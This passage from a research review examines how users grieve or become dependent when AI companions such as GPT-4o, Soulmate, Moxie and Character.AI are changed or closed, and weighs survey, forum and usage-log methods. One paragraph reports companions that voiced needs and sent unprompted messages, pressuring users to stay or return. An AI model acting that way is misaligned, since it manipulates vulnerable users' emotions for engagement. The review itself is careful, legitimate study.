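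Wu notes that these publicly stated reasons may differ from people's motives. Some grieving users may have preferred writing about accountability to telling strangers they missed a chatbot. A demand for consumer rights therefore doesn't show that the writer was unattached.

Wu has tested the reliability of the coding for reasons, but nobody has yet done the same for themes or demands. The test compared one human reader's coding of 200 posts with the majority verdict of five language models. Agreement on the six main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, and was 0.62 for trust and relationships. The broad finding that people had many different reasons is probably safe, but the order of reasons only a few points apart could easily change.

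The language of the posts may matter too. *The GPT-4o Shock*, which covers the first two days after the August removal, found that 78% of 74 Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38% of 76 English ones. The study attributes the gap to culture, but it does not adjust for who was posting, and over 90% of the posts came from X. Its coding rule also put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the more emotional category. These were more common in Japanese, so the rule probably widened the gap.

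### Whether the new models were colder

Many campaigners wrote that the newer models were cold or had lost their empathy. If they were right, their posts were in part describing a real change in the product.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations on subjects such as bereavement, panic attacks and falling in love with the AI. Each script had ten messages, so every model received exactly the same words. The researchers ran each script five times per model, which produced 2,100 replies, and an AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. These are the average scores for three of them:

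| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing a crisis but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. The contrast was greatest in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for noticing the crisis in its second and third replies, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

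This doesn't settle whether users were right. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and many protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the full model. The researchers also tested the models through OpenAI's API with a short neutral instruction, not in ChatGPT as people used it. The first author's company makes the judge, and no human raters checked its scores. Average empathy scores were near 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to show.

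The judge may also have measured the wrong thing. It scored whether a reply recognised and validated the user's feelings, but a model can do that well and still lack the humour or turns of phrase that someone has grown fond of over a year. According to Wu, OpenAI did intend a change in this area, listing a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

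Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users remembered its occasional moments of striking warmth. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, and nobody campaigned to save it. The researchers answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation. This is possible, but they didn't ask any users what they remembered.

If better tests also found no loss of empathy, the case for attachment would be stronger. This would suggest that users rejected an equally kind substitute because it wasn't the AI they knew, which is what identity discontinuity means. However, users who know the model was replaced, and who have read many posts calling the new one cold, may find it cold for that reason alone. Asking users to compare replies without telling them which model wrote each one would help separate these explanations.

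Users may also notice a real change and misdescribe it. A model that is quicker to spot a crisis will probably suggest a helpline more often, which can feel like rejection to someone who only wanted to talk. If the company responded by making the model less alert to crises, it might please most of these users but endanger a few. When coding users' comments, it makes sense to record "colder" as the user's perception and test the product separately. The user's distress is real even if the test finds the product just as warm as before.

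### How users explain the loss

Two users who find that their AI companion has become colder may explain the change differently, and the explanation each accepts seems to affect how they grieve. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied this at the MIT Media Lab in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, using posts from five Reddit forums about Character.AI, Replika, AI partners and chatbots in general. They read about 800 posts, developing categories as they read, and stopped when further posts added nothing new.

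A language model had first picked out 86,551 posts, 28% of those available, that might describe the end or disruption of a relationship. In a random sample of 500 posts, the researchers themselves put the share at 10%. Their figure of over 80,000 posts about endings in the forums is therefore probably much too high, but this has little effect on their reading of the posts, because they discarded irrelevant ones.

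Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that ran it. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Users who held this view and blamed the company tended to believe that the real companion was still there, trapped behind a filter. They kept trying to rescue it with new prompts, saved chats or other apps. One user repeatedly fed old letters and memories into new versions, expecting each time that "she will glitch, and die again". The user described this as an addiction.

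Users who thought the companion itself had changed saw nobody to rescue, and were more likely to look back on the relationship and mourn it. Similarly, people who thought they could reverse the loss kept trying, while those who thought it was permanent were more likely to accept it and turn to other companions or activities. By this reasoning, restoring GPT-4o in August 2025 may have made its final retirement harder to accept, because users had already seen OpenAI reverse one removal.

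Users also generally seemed more at peace with the end of the relationship when they had chosen it themselves, even if it hurt. One had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, and left to live more fully offline. But a married user who deleted an app after spending more and more time in its fantasy world wrote of feeling "empty" and "broken".

The word "death" was a poor guide to whether users believed they had lost a companion permanently. Some who used it meant a permanent loss, while others went on to describe the companion's "reincarnation" on another service, so a word list would not distinguish the two groups.

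Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that users' explanations shape their grief, but rescue attempts and acceptance could instead be stages that the same person goes through. Someone may ask for technical help in the first week and write a farewell in the sixth. The researchers acknowledge that a post's purpose affects which beliefs a reader can see in it. Following the same accounts over several months would show whether people who blame the company stay stuck for longer. People who chose to leave may also have been readier to leave already. Two researchers checked that they agreed on which posts were relevant, but the paper reports no such check for the explanations.

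In the MIT study, only a small minority saw the companion and the underlying model as the same, but Lai found that #keep4o campaigners consistently did, and that few of them wrote about moving a companion elsewhere. The campaign probably attracted people who believed no other model could replace GPT-4o, while those who thought their companion could move had less reason to protest. Its posts are therefore a poor sample of how users in general understand a loss.

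These findings suggest adding three items to the coding scheme: what the writer thinks changed, whether the writer thinks the loss is permanent, and who ended the relationship. In the invented post, the writer blames OpenAI for ending the relationship and treats the loss as reversible by writing "give him back".

### Grief and dependence in teenagers' posts

A user who can't stop trying to revive an AI companion may be grieving, emotionally dependent or both. Researchers often assess dependence with a list of six signs that psychologists developed for behavioural addictions such as problem gaming.

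In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) applied this list to 318 posts on the Character.AI forum by writers who appeared to be 13 to 17. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether love or grief could produce the same sign.

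| Sign | Meaning | Most common evidence, with number of posts | Could love or grief look the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use clashes with other goals or duties | Frustration with their own use (60), putting the app before everything else (40) | Less easily |
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | Attachment to characters (43), obsessive use (30) | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Distress when use stops | Upset over updates (22) | Yes |
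| Tolerance | A growing need for more | Casual use that became serious (13), increasing use (5) | Yes, since friendships also deepen |
| Relapse | Returning after trying to quit | Quitting and coming back (15) | Less easily |
| Mood modification | Use in order to feel better | Improved mood (13) | Yes |

The withdrawal code is a particular problem for studies of disruptions, because 22 of its 33 uses were for teenagers who were upset that the company had changed or removed something. A teenager who cries because Character.AI deleted a favourite character is reacting to a loss the company caused, and coding this as withdrawal treats that reaction as a symptom in the user.

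Conflict and relapse are better evidence of dependence because they can appear while the AI is working normally. One teenager described skipping classes to use the app, and others kept deleting and reinstalling it. A user can also be both attached and dependent. One user who had just lost several characters wrote that depending on them had been "very unhealthy" but that losing them still hurt, so this post should be coded as both.

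A disruption can help some dependent users. In 17 posts, teenagers said they had stopped using Character.AI because its filters had made it dull or frustrating, including one who quit when the app began to block hugs. So when use falls after an update, some users could be relieved while others grieve.

The percentages in this study can't show how common dependence is among teenagers. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so nearly all the writers were already worried about their use. A single researcher applied the final codes. The team discussed the coding, but there was no second coder to measure agreement.

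In a later, broader study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had judged likely to be by teenagers. They see dependence in what the AI displaces, such as sleep, schoolwork or time with other people, rather than in how often someone uses it. They describe a user who had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. They also found that users grieved over quite small changes. One longed for a character's familiar wording and emojis. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent these reactions.

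### When devotion looks like illness

Some researchers object to applying the idea of addiction to technology. As Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues acknowledge, critics point out that the scales for technology addiction derive from models of substance abuse, and that heavy use isn't harmful unless it causes distress or impairs someone's life. A person newly in love could easily meet several of the criteria, though nobody would think she needed treatment. She thinks about her partner all day, feels better in his company, wants more and more of it, and is miserable when he goes away.

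Shame also makes the coding harder. Some teenagers hid their use because they expected others to judge them, and one asked whether it was really bad if it brought joy. The study counts such doubts as conflict, but they may reflect the stigma of loving a chatbot more than any harm from it. Adults feel this stigma too. In Wu's analysis, about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of GPT-4o users as addicted, deluded or otherwise illegitimate.

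The researchers reply that addiction should be judged by its effects on daily life and by loss of control, not by hours of use. They avoid calling the teenagers addicts, although many used the word about themselves. Some described lost sleep, falling grades and repeated failures to stop, which should not be dismissed as devotion.

This answers the objection for conflict and relapse, provided that coders look for concrete harm and don't count embarrassment alone. It works less well for salience, mood modification and distress after a loss, which are also part of ordinary attachment. Distress alone doesn't show dependence, because grief is distressing too. A girl's post saying only that she has cried for days over a deleted character is evidence of grief. It would also be evidence of dependence if she added that she had been skipping school since the spring to talk to him.

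## Surveys, interviews and attachment scales

The girl's post doesn't show whether she had been skipping school, but a researcher could ask her. Researchers can also ask about other details missing from posts, such as how someone slept before the change or whether they had already tried to give up the app. Surveys can also reach people who never post. And researchers can use the same wording to ask about the AI and about a friend, a pet or a favourite app, a comparison that people rarely make in their own posts.

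Interviews can reveal things the researchers didn't ask about. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions for 60 to 80 minutes each (*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, 2026). Six described past trauma, such as losing a loved one, to explain why the relationship worked for them. Eight said they were neurodivergent, although the interviewers hadn't asked about it.

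Genuine respondents are hard to find. The same team's online survey drew 502 responses, of which 80 passed the spam checks and 43 of those passed a further quality check. The $4 gift certificate presumably attracted the spam responses, many of which gave "ChatGPT" or "Grok" as the companion's name. The quality check relied partly on whether an answer seemed plausible, so it may have removed a few real people with unusual stories. Forum moderators also reviewed the questions. Those about how humanlike the companion seemed raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious, so the researchers dropped them from the version for two forums.

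### Before, during or after the loss

A survey before a change records people's ordinary lives and feelings, but they can only imagine the loss. During the change their feelings are fresh, though the people most willing to answer that week are probably the most upset. Afterwards, people have had time to work out what the loss meant to them, but they may also have forgotten some of it, and later events can affect what they remember. Lee and colleagues collected their data from October to December 2025. By then OpenAI had restored GPT-4o and begun switching sensitive conversations to other models, so someone describing August may have mixed in what happened in September.

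Asking the same people several times avoids much of this. *How AI Companionship Develops* used this method to study how relationships grow, treating relationship intensity, attachment and dependence as separate outcomes. No published study seems to have surveyed the same users from before a company disrupted its product until well afterwards.

### Soulmate users in the week of the closure

Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine communication at Syracuse University, surveyed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate in the days before and after it closed in September 2023. She asked open-ended questions about the loss, what they had decided to do about it and how they were coping, and published the results as *Deletion, departure, death* (2024).

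For most of them, the loss was a complicated experience, both emotional and technological, and they described it as a death, either metaphorically or literally. Not everyone was so affected. According to the Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works, a few people were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught. (It gives the number surveyed as 60, probably a rounded figure.)

Users often worked through the coming closure with their companion, and most coped by saving its persona to recreate on another platform. "Death" therefore did not always mean permanent loss, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found on Reddit. A man whom Scientific American calls Mike told Banks of his companion Anne, "I hope she can come back."

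These answers are good evidence that people can experience a closure as losing someone and respond by trying to get the companion back, as attachment theory predicts. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Banks had no comparison group or earlier measure of how her respondents were doing, and people who found the closure a minor nuisance had little reason to take part. The study also seems to have questioned each person only once, either before the closure or just after it, so differences between the early and late answers could reflect differences between the people who gave them rather than changes over time.

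Banks worries that people may go through deep grief without support if others don't recognise the loss as real. Psychologists call this disenfranchised grief, and *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) applies the idea to artificial agents generally. The paper describes such separations as unannounced and without any possibility of reunion, but Soulmate users had about a week's notice and often a plan for reunion. Stigma matters for surveys because people who hide their grief from friends may also play it down to an interviewer. An anonymous online form probably gets franker answers.

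### The families who lost Moxie

Neither of the two main studies of the closure of the company behind Moxie, the talking robot for children, interviewed families, although this seems an obvious case for doing so.

*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's public statements and users' reactions online. It found that the company had missed opportunities to prepare users for their last interactions with the robot, which left parents to handle the emotional and technical consequences. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes one farewell, posted on TikTok by an owner named Heather. When she told Moxie she loved it, the robot said it loved her too and asked whether she had a special memory to share "before we say goodbye".

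Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, surveyed the general public. They searched social media for videos of the shutdown, narrowed 280 results to 11 relevant videos, and combined four clips of distressed children into a four-minute film. They showed it to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. Respondents named the company most often, but also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue after a closure. One respondent was appalled that the robot "was coded to more or less simulate death".

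This shows how adults assign blame after watching children cry. It can't show how many children cried, because the researchers chose clips that showed distress, and parents are more likely to film and post a sobbing child than one who isn't upset. Yang and colleagues also cite a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot. Eighteen families kept the robot after their children had outgrown it, and some still charged it. That suggests a lasting bond of some kind, though those families never faced a shutdown.

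To learn how Moxie's users fared, researchers would have to ask parents about sleep, school and play in the weeks before and after the closure, and talk to the children themselves where possible. Parents' accounts are imperfect evidence, because they may be angry about the money they spent and they had to tell their children the news.

### How close users feel to a Replika

De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 Replika users about their relationships with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand, an app and their Replika. Users rated on a 100-point scale how much they could count on each relationship "when things go wrong" and how satisfied they were with it.

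The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale measures closeness using seven pairs of circles. One circle in each pair stands for the respondent and the other for someone else. The circles barely touch in the first pair and almost coincide in the last. The respondent picks the pair that best describes the relationship. This takes a few seconds and avoids words such as "love", which people use differently.

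Replika came out above a close friend on closeness, support and satisfaction. Only a close family member scored higher.

The sample makes this result less striking. De Freitas and colleagues recruited through four Replika forums on Reddit, where devoted users gather. The respondents felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that these users may be more reclusive than most people. So a Replika could rank above a friend partly because the friendships were weak. Users who saw the Replika as a romantic partner, or had bought a lifetime subscription, felt closer to it than the others did.

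*Beyond Overlap* (He, Lee and Yao, 2026) points out that with a single picture of the circles, researchers can't check whether people answer consistently, and a passing mood or a misunderstanding can shift the result. It proposes four pictures, showing how much the circles overlap, how far apart they are, how central the AI is and how large it is. The team developed these with 195 Chinese students and 513 Chinese employees, and surveyed another 240 people twice, 15 days apart.

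People can also report overlap with an AI without feeling affection for it. Overlap, as He and colleagues use the term, includes treating an AI as an extension of one's own thinking. A programmer who works with a chatbot all day might choose two circles that nearly coincide and feel nothing when the company replaces it. This distinction matters less for Replika, which few people use for work, than for ChatGPT.

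### Imagining the loss

In a second survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that they could never again interact with certain things because they had ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. The users rated two statements about mourning. One was "I would mourn the loss of my Replika", and the other was that life would have less meaning without it.

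People who would merely be annoyed might tick "mourn" because they have no other way to express it. The researchers therefore asked first whether users would be disappointed and frustrated, and told them that they could add comments at the end. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Imagined loss | Mourning | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 75 | 81 |
| Replika | 64 | 75 |
| Favourite brand | 47 | 64 |

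The control seems to have worked. Users expected to be equally disappointed to lose their favourite app or their Replika (75 for each), but they expected to mourn the Replika more, so disappointment alone can't explain the difference.

However, these users also gave a brand 47 for mourning, and hardly anyone mourns a brand, so people evidently use the middle of the scale for quite mild feelings. Replika's 64 is better read relative to the other scores, as about three-fifths of the way from a brand to a pet. The time people spent with each thing explained more of the variation in mourning than the type of thing did, and the direct comparisons between Replika and the others don't adjust for it.

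Recruitment may have raised the scores. Replika's chief executive helped post the survey on the company's official Reddit forum and Discord channel. Users whom the 2023 filters had driven away were unlikely to see it there, and those who did may have wanted to show the company how much their companions mattered. Asking each person about several things removes the effect of someone who scores everything high, but it doesn't make respondents from a fan forum representative of Replika's users.

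The two surveys also reached very different people. Respondents to the first were 31 years old on average and 23% were women, while respondents to the second were 52 on average and 42% were women. Both surveys sampled Replika users from online communities, so the choice of community can change who answers.

### Whether imagined grief predicts real grief

Nobody has yet compared the two in the same people. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how badly, and for how long, an unhappy event will affect them, because they picture the loss and forget that the rest of their lives will carry on. If the same holds for AI companions, 64 is too high.

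Some users could instead underestimate their attachment. A man who thinks of his chatbot as a tool may not notice that he has been telling it about his day for a year until he loses it. If asked beforehand, he would report little attachment, but he would still have a bad week after the loss.

The imagined loss is also simpler than most real ones. The survey told people that the Replika no longer existed and that they would never interact with it again. Real users may face a companion whose replies have turned cold, a model that comes back after a few days, or a close but imperfect copy on another app. Someone might accurately predict her grief at a permanent loss but not her reaction to six months of uncertainty. De Freitas and colleagues' later scenario experiments vary what happens to the companion, but those losses are imaginary too.

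Testing the prediction doesn't require a huge study. If expected and actual grief had a modest correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 people who answered both before and after a loss to have a good chance of detecting it. If half of the original respondents dropped out, researchers would have to start with about 170 users of a companion that later closed or changed, and it is difficult to know in advance which companion will do so.

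### Questionnaires about attachment

Longer questionnaires are meant to measure a bond more precisely than one picture or two statements can. Their developers write dozens of statements, ask users how far they agree, and run a factor analysis, which groups the statements that people tend to answer alike into factors. They then report reliability, which is how consistently people answer the statements in a factor, usually as Cronbach's alpha or McDonald's omega. Both normally run from 0 to 1, and researchers generally accept values above 0.7. High reliability doesn't prove that a scale measures attachment, because five ways of asking whether someone likes an app would also produce consistent answers.

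The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) adapts a standard way of describing human attachment, measuring anxiety (wanting more reassurance than one gets) and avoidance (discomfort with closeness). In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) used EHARS to check their own scale, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). They built the HAABI from interviews with 52 Chinese users and tested it on 673 others. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) developed a third scale with English-speaking users, about three-quarters of whom said their companion was on a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

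| Scale | Factors | Example | Reliability | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHARS, as Chen and colleagues used it | Anxiety (4 items), avoidance (3) | "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me" | 0.89 and 0.74 | 474 Chinese users with an emotional bond |
| HAABI | Emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment, romantic intimacy (5 items each) | A draft item described the AI's care as sincere | 0.76 to 0.82 by factor, 0.91 overall | The same 474, plus 199 who saw AI as a tool or assistant |
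| Machine companionship scale | Eudaimonic exchange (7 items), connective coordination (5) | "My connection with (name) involves mutual care" | 0.93 and 0.92 | 467 users, then 249 others |

None of these studies followed people through a real loss. All three scales can rank users by their answers on one day, but it is unknown whether users who score high would be more distressed after a closure.

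EHARS has a drawback for studying disruptions, because its anxiety items may not identify users who are securely attached. In attachment theory, such people are low in both anxiety and avoidance, so a woman who has relied calmly on the same companion for three years might have an unremarkable anxiety score and still be devastated when it disappears. In *Are one's attachment avoidance toward a particular person and his/her placement*, a study of human relationships, young Czech adults were clearly less avoidant towards the people who ranked highest among their attachments (correlations of −0.43 to −0.60), but anxiety was only weakly related to rank (−0.10 to −0.27). The avoidance items may therefore be a better measure of how much an AI matters to someone than the anxiety items.

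Fear of abandonment also means something different when the partner is software. A person may worry that a boyfriend will lose interest, but Chen and colleagues note that with an AI the threat comes from a platform update or a policy, which the user can't prevent.

The HAABI addresses this more directly, because one of its four factors is distress at being cut off from the AI or losing it. In the interviews behind it, the researchers asked people how they would feel if their whole chat history vanished and the AI no longer remembered them. They later write that nearly every participant expressed strong distress at the prospect, but by their own coding, 33 of the 52 (63%) reacted negatively to losing access or memory. All 52 had volunteered as people with an emotional connection to an AI.

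HAABI scores are much higher among people who report a closer relationship with the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who called the AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.2, those who called it a confidant 3.6, and those who called it a friend, partner or relative 4.2. This supports the scale, but only weakly, because someone who has just described an AI as her boyfriend will naturally agree that the bond feels real. Scores correlated more strongly with the share of conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent (0.27), so the scale isn't simply measuring heavy use. A high score isn't in itself a sign of harm, since people with stronger bonds were also more likely to say that talking to the AI gave their lives meaning.

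The researchers removed every statement for which agreement meant a weaker bond, because people answered those differently from the rest. Anyone who tends to agree with survey statements regardless of their content will therefore appear strongly bonded. The four factors also overlap considerably (correlations of 0.57 to 0.81), so separation anxiety may add less to the total score than its name suggests.

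Banks set out to measure something more positive, the experience of good company. The first factor, eudaimonic exchange, covers feeling that the connection is fulfilling and makes one better. Users could also rate a good tutor or a capable coding assistant highly on this factor. The second, connective coordination, covers being together, mutual care and a strong bond, and is much closer to attachment. People with strong practical motives for using the AI scored higher on the first factor and lower on the second. People who saw the AI as a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.9 out of 7 on connective coordination, compared with 3.2 for those who saw it as an assistant or collaborator.

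Banks asked respondents to paste in two conversations with their companion, which probably kept out many of the impostors who were a problem for Lee and colleagues. She checked whether scores correlated with loneliness in the same survey, not whether they predicted later outcomes. Higher scores on one of the two factors were weakly correlated with less loneliness in the first sample, but neither factor was correlated with it in the second.

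Other scales divide the subject differently. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 scale by Hu and others that measures four behaviours from attachment theory, including separation distress. A 2026 scale by Kasturiratna and Hartanto covers emotional closeness, the use of AI as a substitute for people, and "normative regard". Because definitions vary, two studies that both report "attachment" could be measuring rather different things.

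### Questionnaires about dependence

The items in dependence scales are mostly about AI in general. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, used several of these scales. One item from an AI dependence scale reads "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". Another item, on emotional dependence, is about always needing chatbots to be available.

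Neither item asks about a particular AI or separates emotional dependence from practical reliance. A lonely man who talks to one character every night could agree with both items, and so could a student with an essay due tomorrow. People who moved to another chatbot after a disruption could score as low as people who had never been upset, because they would be able to use a chatbot again. The study also found that young adults' reported behavior didn't match some current ideas of dependence, especially those based on time spent with AI.

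Agreement with another item in the study, "I rely too much on AI chatbots", may reflect only guilt, since a conscientious person might agree after using them for only an hour a week. Concrete harm is better evidence, as it is when coding posts.

### A short set of questions

None of the long scales has been shown to predict distress after a loss, so there is little reason to make upset users answer 20 items. A few questions could cover the main distinctions. In the table, the circles and the statements about bonds and mourning come from the studies above. The wording of the other questions is new, and researchers would need to test it first.

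| Question | What it is for | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Which pair of circles best shows you and (name)? | Closeness | Every time |
| "My connection with (name) is a strong bond" | Closeness, in words | Before |
| "I would mourn the loss of (name)" and "I would be disappointed", then the same for a favourite app | Expected grief, compared with ordinary annoyance | Before, and in the present tense afterwards |
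| "An equally good AI would make up for losing (name)" | Attachment if people disagree, practical reliance if they agree | Every time |
| In the past 14 days, on how many did using AI, or being without it, cost you sleep, work, study or time with people? | Emotional dependence | Every time |
| "The (name) I talk to now is the same one as before" | Identity discontinuity | After, if a version still exists |
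| What, if anything, have you lost? | Whatever the other questions miss | After |

Each person's score for their favourite app serves as a baseline. If someone scores 90 for mourning the companion and 85 for mourning a weather app, the 90 is weak evidence of a special attachment to the companion. The question about the past 14 days also needs an answer from before the change, to distinguish long-standing dependence from a short-lived reaction.

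The first survey has to come before any announcement, so researchers would need to survey users regularly without knowing which company will act next. If a company announces a change in advance, a second survey before the change would measure the distress that the warning causes. Further surveys could follow within a week of the change, after a month and after six months. The last two would show whether users had recovered, had found a replacement or were still trying to revive the old companion.

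Recruiting from a general survey panel would be better than recruiting from fan forums, but it requires a large panel. If 4% of British adults use AI daily for company or emotional support, as the AI Security Institute's survey suggests, a panel of 10,000 would include about 400 such users, spread over many products. A disruption at one company might affect only a few dozen of them. Researchers could add volunteers from forums and analyse them separately.

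Researchers should also collect an email address or phone number that doesn't depend on the app. When a service closes, they lose their usual way of reaching its users, and the people hardest to find again may include both those who recovered quickly and those who are doing worst. Lee and colleagues learned during their interviews that questions about model changes needed particular care, and they prepared lists of local support for participants. A survey sent in the week of a closure needs at least the same precautions, because some recipients will have just lost the companion they normally talked to about their day.

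## Reading usage records and conversation logs

A company that runs an AI companion has records of when each person opened the app, how long they stayed and what they typed, so it can study users after a change without finding them again or persuading them to answer questions. The records include people who would never post on a forum or fill in a questionnaire. They also start before anyone knew a change was coming, so they provide the baseline that surveys usually lack.

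Outsiders rarely see usage records or conversation logs, and for good reason, since the chats are intimate and few users expected anyone else to read them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that when Character.AI went up for sale, a coalition of state attorneys general wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs. Most outside research therefore depends on figures that companies choose to publish, estimates from traffic-tracking firms, or chats that users donate.

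### What each record could show

None of these records measures attachment directly, and each has at least one duller explanation.

| Record | What it could show about attachment | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How often someone opens the app | Seeking closeness throughout the day | Habit, work, notifications |
| Session length | Absorption in the relationship | A long story or task, or an idle open window |
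| Time of day | Turning to the AI for comfort at night | Shift work, insomnia |
| Return after an outage | Distress at separation, if the user keeps trying and comes back at once | An unfinished task, or nothing else to do |
| Choice of an older model | Loyalty to one particular AI | Liking its prose, or a work routine built around it |
| Export of chats | Wanting to keep the shared history or rebuild the companion elsewhere | Keeping work records, or tidying up before closing an account |
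| Cancellation | Protest, or giving up on a companion that no longer seems the same | Price, a lost feature, or a successful attempt to cut down |
| Move to a rival app | Searching for the lost companion | A better or cheaper product |

Cancellation is especially hard to interpret, because an attached user might cancel in protest or keep paying, hoping the old companion will return. Some users also stay because they feel guilty. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often expressed needs, which made participants feel responsible for the companion's wellbeing and pressured them to stay or come back. One participant's companion also sent unprompted messages. A visit that starts two minutes after such a message is weaker evidence of attachment than one the user started without a prompt, so a company should count the two separately.

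How often people use an AI may reveal more about their dependence on it than how long each session lasts. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 young adults described themselves as dependent on AI chatbots. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and their use had grown more. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. But only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so frequent use may mostly reflect practical reliance.

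### Two users with the same hours

In an invented example, Tom and Maya each talk to a companion from 8 to 10 every evening. One Tuesday the service fails at 7 pm and comes back at 1 am.

| | Tom | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use in the previous week | 14 | 14 |
| Attempts to connect during the outage | 2 | 40 |
| First session afterwards | Wednesday, 8 pm | Wednesday, 1:05 am |
| Total use on Wednesday | 2 hours | 5 hours |
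| Part of that at times when the user is normally offline | None | 3 hours |

A ranking by hours would put Tom and Maya level, and a rule that flags anyone above ten hours a week would flag both. During the outage, though, Tom watched a film and went to bed, while Maya kept trying all evening, stayed up until the service came back, talked until four and slept through her morning shift.

The company's records would show the 40 attempts and the three hours in the middle of the night, but not the missed shift, which is the best evidence of dependence. A researcher would have to ask Maya about her work. The researcher would also want to see the same pattern in several outages, since Maya might have had a personal crisis that Tuesday.

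The outage also doesn't show which of them is more attached. If Maya would have been content with any chatbot that night, she is dependent on chatbots but not attached to this one. Tom may love his companion but have stayed calm because he expected it back by morning.

Evidence from real users also suggests that the amount of use is hard to interpret without knowing its purpose. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing overall, but people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it intensively. This may be because unhappy people are more likely to look for a companion, but a company that tracked only intensity would still miss the difference between the groups.

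### Character.AI after its ban on under-18s

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reports estimates from the web traffic firm Similarweb for the period just before the ban. The site had about 184 million visits a month. Its users averaged 26 visits a month of 18 minutes each, compared with 13 visits of about 6 minutes for ChatGPT. That is nearly eight hours a month on Character.AI and a little over one on ChatGPT.

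The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave a much higher average of 80 minutes of chatting a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That would be about 40 hours a month. Similarweb's estimate covers the website and not the phone app, and Anand's average may include only people who chatted on a given day. The two figures differ fivefold, so researchers can't safely measure a change in use by comparing one source's figure from before an event with the other's from after it.

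Neither Character.AI nor Similarweb appears to have published figures for the site's traffic after the ban. PPC Land reports the nearest figure, which is 5% growth in Similarweb's whole "Character & Chat" category in the two weeks to 16 January 2026. General chatbots grew by 2% in the same fortnight after falling by 10% over the holidays, so some of the 5% probably came from people returning to their routines. The category's growth is very weak evidence that teenagers moved to other companion apps.

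Even exact traffic figures would be a poor measure of attachment, because teenagers stopped chatting when the company locked them out. Better measures would be how many kept trying to open their old chats, came back to read them, or opened new accounts as adults. Only Character.AI could count these, and it would have to allow for the heaviest users losing access later than the rest. Jones describes a grace period in which some young "power users" kept an hour of chat for several more weeks with characters they already knew.

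### How many people still chose GPT-4o

When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it wrote that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the figure in an article about users revolting against the retirement.

Most ChatGPT users could not choose GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could use the menu of models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

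The number of people is also uncertain, because OpenAI did not say whether it meant 0.1% of daily or weekly users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Platformer, so 0.1% of weekly users would be more than 800,000 people. The same percentage of daily users would be fewer people.

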